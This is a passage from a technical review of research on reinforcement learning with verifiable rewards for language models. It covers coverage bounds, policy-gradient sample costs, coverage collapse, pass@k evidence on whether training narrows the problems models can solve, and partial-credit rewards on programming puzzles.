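up to constants, including one in the exponent. The only alternative is to grade a fixed share of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text.

Suppose the base model gives the one correct response a probability of one in a million, and R_max is 1. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives that response a probability of 99.8%, so C_cov and the number of samples needed are both about a million. With β = 0.1, the bound drops to about 22,000, but only because the stronger penalty limits even the best policy to giving the correct response a probability of just 2%.

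In the proof, only one of many responses is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which. It can search by sampling from the base model, which takes about C_cov samples. Or it can adjust the parameters to try to make the good response likely, but this works only if the new parameters point in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

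The number of graded responses can be far smaller. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward between responses are a linear function of d features, which the algorithm has for every response it samples. After grading enough varied responses to estimate the d weights, it can predict the rewards of the rest. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs on the order of d²/ε² graded responses to get within ε of the best policy, regardless of the base model's coverage. But being able to predict the reward of any proof doesn't provide a way to find a good one, and nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently.

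Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm keeps the numbers of graded and sampled responses near their lower limits. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model and sends a pair for grading only if the difference between their features is unlike that of the pairs already graded. It fits a reward formula to the results, then samples from the base model again and keeps responses with a probability that rises with their predicted reward, ignoring unreliable predictions. The number of graded responses doesn't depend on coverage, while the number of sampled responses grows with C_cov.

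So the obstacle is search, and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't remove it. This matters for RLVR because the lower bound applies to generating answers, which takes the model thousands of tokens, while a program can often check an answer with little compute.

Adding an exploration bonus to the training loss isn't enough either. Foster and colleagues prove this for any algorithm that grades only responses sampled directly from the policies it trains. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems is true, such an algorithm can't both grade few responses and run fast. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because it filters the base model's samples before grading them.

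Under one further assumption, a second algorithm from Foster and colleagues can need far less computation. The amount depends on the coverage coefficient for each token rather than for the whole response, even though the algorithm grades only complete responses. If π* at most doubles the probability of each token, the token-level coefficient is 2, but over 30 tokens the whole-response coefficient can reach 2^30, or about a billion. The algorithm restarts from partial responses and works backwards from the last token. The further assumption is that there are features from which a linear formula can predict how promising each continuation of a partial response is. This is close to assuming that the model already contains the information needed to give partial credit.

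### What policy gradient can reach

PPO and GRPO are much simpler than these algorithms. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simple algorithm related to them. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of T tokens, each from a vocabulary of k, and the reward is 1 only if every token matches. The model computes its logits as a linear function of fixed features, so training changes only one layer of weights. The analysis assumes that some setting of these weights, scaled to length 1, gives the correct next token a logit at least γ higher than any other token's whenever the preceding tokens are correct. A larger γ, called the margin, makes the problem easier.

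For each prompt, the current model makes one attempt. If it fails, the algorithm draws more attempts from an even mixture of the base model and uniformly random text, until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. Only successes change the weights. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the number of reward queries needed to raise that probability to 1 − ε is about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

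leaving out constants and logarithms. Training takes about 1/(εγ²) prompts, and the current model gets most of them right at the first try, for one query each. It makes only about 1/γ² mistakes altogether, as in the classic analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. Each mistake then costs about 1/α queries to put right. With γ = 0.1, ε = 5% and α = 1%, the total is 12,000 queries. With α at one in a million, it is 100 million.

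This algorithm is partly off-policy because it keeps sampling from the base model even after training has changed the policy. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse a fully on-policy version, which behaves similarly but has a slower guaranteed rate.

In a real set of prompts, α varies from prompt to prompt. To bring the average error below ε, the algorithm can fail on the hardest prompts as long as they make up no more than a share ε of the total. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the value of α for the hardest remaining prompt the likelihood quantile, and the number of attempts needed is about one over this quantile. If the base model does no better than random text on that prompt, the quantile is k^(−T) and the number of attempts grows exponentially with length.

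They illustrate this with synthetic prompts in 32 clusters, responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. After supervised training, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^(−12) in four clusters. Policy gradient with an outcome reward then ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples. It improved many of the other clusters but left these four at zero, and the average error levelled off. The four clusters received about 500,000 attempts in total, with an expected number of successes below 10^(−6), so practice on them could not have helped. All the clusters share the rule for how each token depends on the one before, so progress elsewhere might have helped with these four, but any such effect was too small to show.

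The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled the pre-trained and finished models 64 times each on 500 mathematics problems. The finished model had the higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but both had an estimated quantile of zero on the hardest problems. Sixty-four samples are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one in a billion, and the sampler also discarded unlikely tokens.

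They also prove that no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case if it receives only outcome rewards. Better supervised training of the base model doesn't avoid the problem. Any supervised method can produce a model with a likelihood quantile of k^(−T) if it has fewer than about 1/(εγ²) labelled examples. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already reduces the error to ε, leaving little for reinforcement learning to improve.

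Real models do better than this worst case. Codex, for instance, failed many problems with one sample but could solve them within 100. On such problems 1/α is small enough to be practical, and policy gradient gets enough correct samples to learn from.

Process rewards change the worst case completely. Suppose that after each token, a checker reports whether the response is still correct so far. The algorithm can then find the first token, keep it, and move on to the second, so the costs of the tokens add up instead of multiplying. For a vocabulary of ten tokens and a base model no better than chance, the search for one correct response compares as follows:

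| Length of response | Attempts with an outcome reward | Checks with a process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10 | 10 |
| 4 tokens | 10,000 | 40 |
| 10 tokens | 10 billion | 100 |
| 100 tokens | 10^100 | 1,000 |

Process rewards also greatly reduce how much the base model must already know. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem with a 25% chance at each step, checking after every step reduces the work from about a million full attempts to about 40 tries at single steps. In the synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the probability of a correct response in the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed. However, the proof assumes a perfect checker that is given the one correct response in advance. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how a developer could learn such a reward efficiently.

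### Losing coverage during training

On-policy training samples from a model that keeps changing, unlike best-of-N, which always samples from the base model. Good coverage at the start therefore helps on-policy training only if it lasts. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage may not last even while the reward rises, a problem they call coverage collapse.

The counterexample uses REINFORCE with exact gradients on a single prompt, with a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts affects training. The base model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. For any small ε, there are rewards for which C_π grows during training to exp(c/√ε), where c is a constant, before the policy comes within ε of the best possible reward. Training takes at least a comparable number of steps, and dividing ε by four doubles the exponent.

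A made-up case shows how the best response can lose probability. Response A has reward 1 and probability 17%. Response B has reward 0.9 and probability 50%. The other 33% is spread over a huge number of responses with reward 0. The average reward is 0.62, and the gradient for each response's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and this average:

- A: 0.17 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.065
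- B: 0.50 × (0.9 − 0.62) = 0.14
- Each of the others: almost zero, because its probability is tiny

After a step of size 1, B's probability is 52.9%, A's has fallen to 16.7%, and the average reward has risen to 0.643. A is the better response, but B gains more because the model already produces it more often. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best response's probability falls much further. Once that response is very rare, its gradient is tiny, and the reward stays flat for a long time.

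A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent coverage from becoming exponentially worse. The penalty's coefficient β can be no larger than about ε, or the policy could never improve enough. A penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after coverage has already deteriorated that much.

The remedy is to move the reference. Training proceeds in rounds, and at the start of each round the penalty's reference becomes the current policy π_t instead of the base model. The ideal result of a round is

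$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, with β = 1, A's weight is multiplied by 2.72 and B's by 2.46, while the others' stay the same. After rescaling, A has a probability of 22.9% and B 60.8%. The best response always gets the largest factor, so its probability can only rise. Because progress adds up over rounds, the penalty can now be strong, which keeps each round easy. After m exact rounds, the gap to the best possible reward is at most (β log C_base)/m, where C_base is the base model's response coverage.

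Real rounds only approximate the ideal result, but if each one comes close enough, Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same rate. They also prove that on most prompts the model always stays at least half as likely as the base model to give a best response. For 100 rounds, "most" means at least 79% of prompts, which is a fairly weak guarantee. For a version of PPO with resets and a linear model over fixed features, the numbers of samples and gradient steps grow in proportion to C_base/ε³, instead of exponentially in 1/√ε. In a simulation on a variant of the counterexample, resetting every 100 steps avoided the long plateau.

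Some training methods, including ProRL and DeepSeek's, already reset the reference model. But many systems take only one to four gradient steps per batch and omit the penalty. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning the number of steps and the penalty together would help.

Resets preserve the base model's coverage but don't create coverage of skills it lacks. The work required is still proportional to C_base, even when C_base is a million. The counterexample also needs rewards strictly between 0 and 1. With a pass-or-fail reward and a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. With many prompts, the average reward can rise while the model gets worse at some of them, but this proof doesn't establish how often that happens or how much worse the model gets.

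### What the proofs leave out

Most of these results are for models with fixed features, where training adjusts only a final layer, and the collapse theorem uses a separate parameter for each response. Training a deep network also changes its features, so practice on some problems can improve its representation of others. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models behaves much like training on fixed features. This seems more plausible for short runs than long ones. The programming experiments in which reward stayed near zero and then suddenly climbed are hard to explain if each problem's chance of success stays fixed until its first success.

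The lower bounds also describe worst cases. A proof that every algorithm fails on some problem needs only one such problem, which may look nothing like those in a training set. Finding a hidden response when similar responses give no clue to it is more like guessing a password than solving a mathematics problem, where a failed attempt may share most of its steps with a correct one.

Measuring coverage of whole responses makes many tasks look harder than they are. A theorem may have thousands of acceptable proofs, each with a tiny probability, and the model needs to find only one. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of the final answer, adding up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. This measure is enough for best-of-N when only the answer counts, but it also gives credit for lucky guesses.

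The largest gap in the theory is that it doesn't account for transfer between problems. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bounds with a single prompt, as do Huang and colleagues, so the bounds describe how hard a problem is to solve in isolation, with no easier problem for the model to learn from. In a real run, the model practises on thousands of problems at once, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows the minimum a base model needs for reinforcement learning to work.

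## What happened to the range of problems models can solve

If reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes more common, a trained model should beat its base model when each gets one try, and the base model should catch up as the number of tries grows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that, with enough tries, base models usually overtook the trained models, which had apparently lost the ability to solve some problems.

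### Base models overtake with enough tries

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school word problems to the AIME competition. They also tested programming models and a model that reads images, most of which had gone through SFT before reinforcement learning. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Each model tried each mathematics problem 128 or 1,024 times.

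The trained models scored higher with one try, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models passed them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Held-out problems, 1 try | Held-out problems, 256 tries |
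|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the held-out problems nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, before most of the drop in pass@256. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 steps, then fell to 95.4%. So the range of problems a model can solve doesn't have to narrow at every stage of training, at least when the base model already solves nearly all of them.

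The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. The base model had 25 such problems and wrote at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, there were only six clear cases for each model, and the base model reasoned validly in five and the trained model in four.

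They also asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text of T tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

On two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about as high a probability per token as its own most typical responses. Two problems are too few to support Yue and colleagues' conclusion that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Perplexity, the measure used in this comparison, also averages over tokens, so a single decisive step can have little effect on it. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

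By contrast, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its much stronger R1 model, solved more problems than the base model at every k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation from DeepSeek helped even on questions the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. These gains may come from the teacher's greater knowledge, but *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning with the same base model and data set. SFT kept or widened the range on all six benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, narrowed it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% and SFT 36% with one try, but with 256 tries DAPO scored 55% and SFT 67%.

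### Why practice can narrow the range

A problem that gives no learning signal shouldn't get harder by itself. For the range to shrink, training on some problems has to do damage elsewhere. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace how this happens. Suppose one small update, with learning rate η, trains the model on response y to problem x. Its effect on a response y′ to another problem x′ is roughly

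$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where A is the advantage. If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding y also makes y′ more likely. If they point in opposing directions, rewarding y makes y′ less likely, and when y′ is a correct solution Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

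Problems the model already solves fairly often have the most influence on the shared parameters. In the simplest case, a single logit sets the probability of success, p. The average push towards success is p(1 − p) under REINFORCE and about √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under REINFORCE, a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries gets 1/250 of the push that a problem it solves half the time gets. Under GRPO, it gets about 1/16. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't make up for this because, as in the earlier example with logits, the probability they lose goes mainly to whatever else was already likely, right or wrong.

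Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 problems. As training went on, the models gave less and less probability to correct solutions that their base models had written. Stronger interference between two checkpoints was associated with a larger drop in pass@128. The problems the models got worse at were typically those whose correct solutions had been unlikely from the start.

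The Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either in code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better at first on the training problems, so training moved the models towards it everywhere, including on Minerva, where code had worked better. Pass@256 on Minerva fell from 71% to 65% for the smaller model and from 67% to 61% for the larger.

A hypothetical example shows why such a loss can stay hidden for a while. Suppose a problem can be solved only with code, and code works one time in ten. If the model uses code in half its attempts, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If it uses code in only 1% of attempts, each has a 0.1% chance, and the chance of at least one success in 256 falls to 23%.

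Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's single most likely response is wrong. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with a forward KL penalty, which increases when the model stops producing responses the base model would write. Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO lowered pass@k at the largest k below the base model's in ten of the twelve cases, while SELF raised it above the base model's in nine. SELF's one-try accuracy was close to GRPO's. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from the usual training method, and that on-policy training can avoid it.

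### The same trade in agents

Language models read a lot of mathematics and code in pre-training, but much less text in which an agent calls tools over many turns. If reinforcement learning adds skills anywhere, one might expect it to do so there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 open base models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, with the finished versions their developers released. Each model got up to 128 attempts per task on three tool-use benchmarks. Base models don't know the usual tool-calling format, so they ran in a harness with a plain prompt that described the tools, a lenient parser that read their calls, and no solved examples.

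In WebShop, an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The results for Gemma-4-31B were:

| Outcome of 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Some succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| None succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model solved 88% of the tasks at least once, while the finished model solved 56%. The base model overtook the finished one at about three attempts, whereas the smallest Gemma 4 base model still hadn't overtaken its finished version at 128.

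Oh and colleagues summarise such curves by how much a model gains from retries:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

Here m is the average of pass@k over budgets from one try to K − 1. The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the finished model's. With K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the finished model solves more tasks. A finished model that solved 90% of tasks every time and the rest never would have an S of zero, because retries wouldn't help it. A base model that solved only half the tasks, but needed retries to solve some of them, would have a higher S. The WebShop table is therefore better evidence of a narrower range than the count of positive taxes.

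The comparison can't show which training stage caused the loss, because the developers haven't fully disclosed how they made the finished models, which may combine SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Cleaner evidence comes from Oh and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One-try success rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while success within 128 tries fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then raised the sampling temperature on puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it on those it had mastered. This brought one-try success to 61.1% and recovered about two thirds of the lost range. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly distinguishes easy prompts, which benefit from sharpening, from prompts at the edge of a model's ability, which need varied attempts.

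Some evidence on agents points the other way. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues in which reinforcement learning enabled agents to solve problems that their base model could not.

### Longer training

The best-known case that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL as arguing that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. On this view, earlier experiments stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a range of tasks.

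*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same line of models, describes the method. The team started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Whenever progress stalled or test scores fell, they made the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and restarted the optimiser. They say a fixed reference can hold training back by penalising useful departures from the base model.

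Scores on a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the base model had put its answers in the wrong kind of marker and so scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the NVIDIA team attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

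Wu and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on ProRL, then compared trained models with their base models problem by problem. Most problems got between 1,024 and 16,384 tries, though OLMo-2-1B got only 256:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
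| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are luck, since when two models have the same very small chance of solving a problem, one may solve it while the other doesn't. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

Still, some of the gains look real. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the first ProRL version kept its lead over the model it was trained from at the largest number of tries. On a harder graph-colouring task, training raised the score from 12% to 96% with one try, although both models reached 100% with 2,048. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one try but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

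Gains and losses can also offset each other within a single run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total hid the gains. Some of the newly solved problems would have been solved without any training. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and has just failed 256 times, it still has a 23% chance of solving it in the next 256. A further result is harder to attribute to chance. Training only on groups in which all eight rollouts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Plain GRPO makes no update on such groups, so this result depends on a different way of using failures.

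The starting point also seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint, but slightly lowered it when applied after supervised fine-tuning.

### Lucky guesses

All these comparisons rely on pass@k, and at large k a model can score well by guessing. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns of this for tasks with few possible answers. On the AIME, a program that picks one of the 1,000 possible answers at random each time has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right within 1,024 tries, and a 99.97% chance within 8,192.

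Some published figures look much weaker beside this. On AIME 2024 with 8,192 tries, Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for the base model and 83.3% for the first ProRL version. The random program would score higher than both. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO cut the small Llama model's pass@1024 on AIME 2025 from 48% to 25%. But the model's one-try accuracy was below 0.4% before and after, so the drop may only mean that its guesses became less varied. Each year's AIME also has just 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

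*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. A smaller DeepSeek model judged each chain of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. With the stricter count, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The lead was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

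Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, it gets a higher advantage on average. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are sound, and these are right 90% of the time, while unsound attempts are right 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, and the average advantage under GRPO is about +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for unsound ones. The argument requires that some attempts are sound to begin with, because otherwise the only correct answers to reinforce are those that unsound reasoning reached by chance.

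The stricter count didn't favour the trained model on every benchmark. It made little difference on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries, and it showed no improvement on Minerva. Because reasoning had to be complete as well as correct, the judge may also have rejected more of the base model's solutions if their reasoning was terser.

Guessing probably accounts for much of the base models' lead on AIME after many attempts, but not for their lead in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. When Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, the curves for the other 18 still followed a similar pattern.

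### Settings, and what a thousand tries can show

A model's measured range also depends on the set-up used to test it. Oh and colleagues' harness raised the average pass@32 of eight base models on one tool-use benchmark from 15% to 49% without changing the models. Without the harness, much of what finished models do on this benchmark would have looked like a new skill. The same harness made finished models worse on average, so the researchers tested each kind of model in the set-up that suited it.

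Training makes a model's output less varied, but this only partly explains why the trained model solves a narrower range of problems. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. It then solved slightly more problems at large k than before, but still fewer than the base model.

No number of failed tries proves that a model can't solve a problem. If all n tries fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That is 2.3% after 128 tries, 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.04% after 8,192. Even 0.3% can be enough for training, because at that rate a run with 1,000 similar problems and 16 rollouts for each would produce nearly 50 successes in one pass. So a problem that moves from "never solved" to "solved" may be one that the base model could already solve occasionally.

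Whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has the skill depends on whether the user can identify the correct attempt. A programmer with reliable tests can run 1,000 attempts and keep the one that passes, so a base model may well be the better choice for that purpose. Someone who needs one trustworthy answer to a medical question has no such test and can't tell the correct response from the 999 wrong ones.

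A rare success is useful for learning if the reasoning behind it is sound, because RLVR can make such successes common. Pass@k at large k is best read as a rough measure of how many problems offer them. A model that goes from 12% to 96% on hard graph colouring has learned to do it by any ordinary standard, even if its base model would have found a correct solution within 2,048 tries.

### Larger models

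Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 35 billion parameters. In these models, the loss seems to grow with size. Oh and colleagues found that larger base models overtook their fine-tuned versions after fewer attempts, and Nguyen and colleagues found more severe narrowing in larger models.

The largest public test shows a different pattern. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model with a trillion parameters and tracked pass@1024 early in training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while one-try accuracy kept climbing. The paper calls the initial rise an expansion of the model's range, but it also describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant since pre-training, which is close to saying they were already there but very rare. Because the measurements cover only early training, they can't rule out a later decline like the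 one in Yue and colleagues' runs.

Other work on large models reports big gains but doesn't measure the range of problems the models can solve. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on five sets of tasks, with no SFT stage, and improved its scores on twelve benchmarks by between 4.5 and 13.8 points. They gave each task between one and ten attempts, too few to show whether the starting model could have solved the newly solved tasks with more attempts. Their reading of the attempts suggests that training made existing good habits more frequent. On a benchmark of office tasks, the model opened the inbox or the chat program in 26% of tasks before training and 59% after.

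There is no comparable public evidence for the strongest closed models. Their developers don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't sample from them thousands of times and compare.

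## Partial credit and easier problems as a way in

Standard mathematics benchmarks are a poor test of whether practice can teach a model a new skill, because outsiders rarely know what the base model saw in pre-training. Some researchers have therefore built artificial tasks that a particular model always fails. They have got on-policy training started on these tasks, without showing the model a solution, by giving credit for partly correct answers and by adding easier problems to the training set.

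### Credit for each test passed

The DELTA benchmark, from *RL Grokking Recipe*, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours. A factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour at the end. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, so a language model is very unlikely to have seen programs like these. The prompt explains the language and gives one short example.

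In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR (blue, then three reds). The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been fine-tuned and solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries. One of its failed programs looks for a B followed by three Rs and rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit. It therefore rejects BBRRR, even though that tape contains BRRR. A correct program has to treat the second B as a possible new start.

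The researchers trained this model with GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts for each. With a pass-or-fail reward, which requires a program to handle every test tape correctly, the model learned nothing. When they instead rewarded the share of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched a model warmed up in this way back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the finished model solved essentially all of the 100 held-out puzzles.

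The flat stretch probably contained a fair number of successes. At 768 programs per step, 450 steps produce about 346,000 programs. If one in 10,000 is correct, there are about 35 successes, and if one in 1,000 is correct, about 350. GRPO gives such rare successes large advantages. All HAS puzzles also have the same solution apart from the colours, so a success on one helps with the rest.

Partial credit alone may have stalled because a program can pass many tests without doing the task. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the robot's tape lacks the pattern. Such a program receives no reward under the later pass-or-fail scheme.

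*RL Grokking Recipe* calls the sudden jump "grokking", a term for when a model memorises a small training set and only much later begins to generalise. The resemblance is loose, because here success on the training puzzles themselves stays low and then jumps. The same pattern appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, and on a second type of puzzle, REGEX, where performance collapsed as training continued. Replaying the model's own recent successes made the jump come earlier but slowed the improvement after it.

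The warm-up doesn't always work. In the PREPEND family, the factory has to put new colours at the front of the tape. It can add colours only at the end, so it has to move the whole old tape round behind the new colours and detect when to stop. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program.

To study how far a learned skill carries, the researchers used different tasks, so the results don't show whether the HAS skill transfers. The same base model had to write programs that predict where an object bouncing inside a container will be at a given time. It could already solve a few basic problems, so they used a pass-or-fail reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% at around step 200. On new problems, the trained model scored as follows:

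| New problems | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| Practised kinds, basic level | 70–85% |
| Practised kinds, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Practised kinds, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Practised kinds, three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two practised kinds combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the path repeat perfectly | Near 0% |

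Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. The researchers think combination worked well because a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code fairly directly, whereas problems with repeating paths require a new idea.

### Partial credit on ordinary programming problems

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that partial credit doesn't help on ordinary programming problems, even though these nearly always come with tests. This suggests it isn't a general way in. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems, mostly from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. With GRPO, rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning in their main model, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. By the end of training, the model solved 40.9%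 of held-out problems with one try, against 40.6% after pass-or-fail training. With 16 tries, the figures were 55.6% and 57.6%.

The two versions of this model also solved nearly the same training problems. They differed on only 97, and each solved about half of those. Li and colleagues also tried a two-stage schedule like DELTA's, with partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps, but it made no real difference.

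In groups whose rewards varied, 47% of rollouts scored between 0 and 1, but the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass all the small tests and time out on the large ones, even though no small change would make it fast enough. A program with the right algorithm and one mistake may fail nearly every test and so earn less partial credit than the brute-force one. When no rollout in a group was fully correct, Li and colleagues found that the updates from partly correct ones pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out.

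This result is compatible with DELTA's. HAS is one skill in 742 variations, so small gains add up. Li and colleagues' problems need many different algorithms, and each problem appeared only about 14 times in the whole run. Their base models could also already solve many of the problems, so a warm-up had less room to help.

### Easier problems on star graphs

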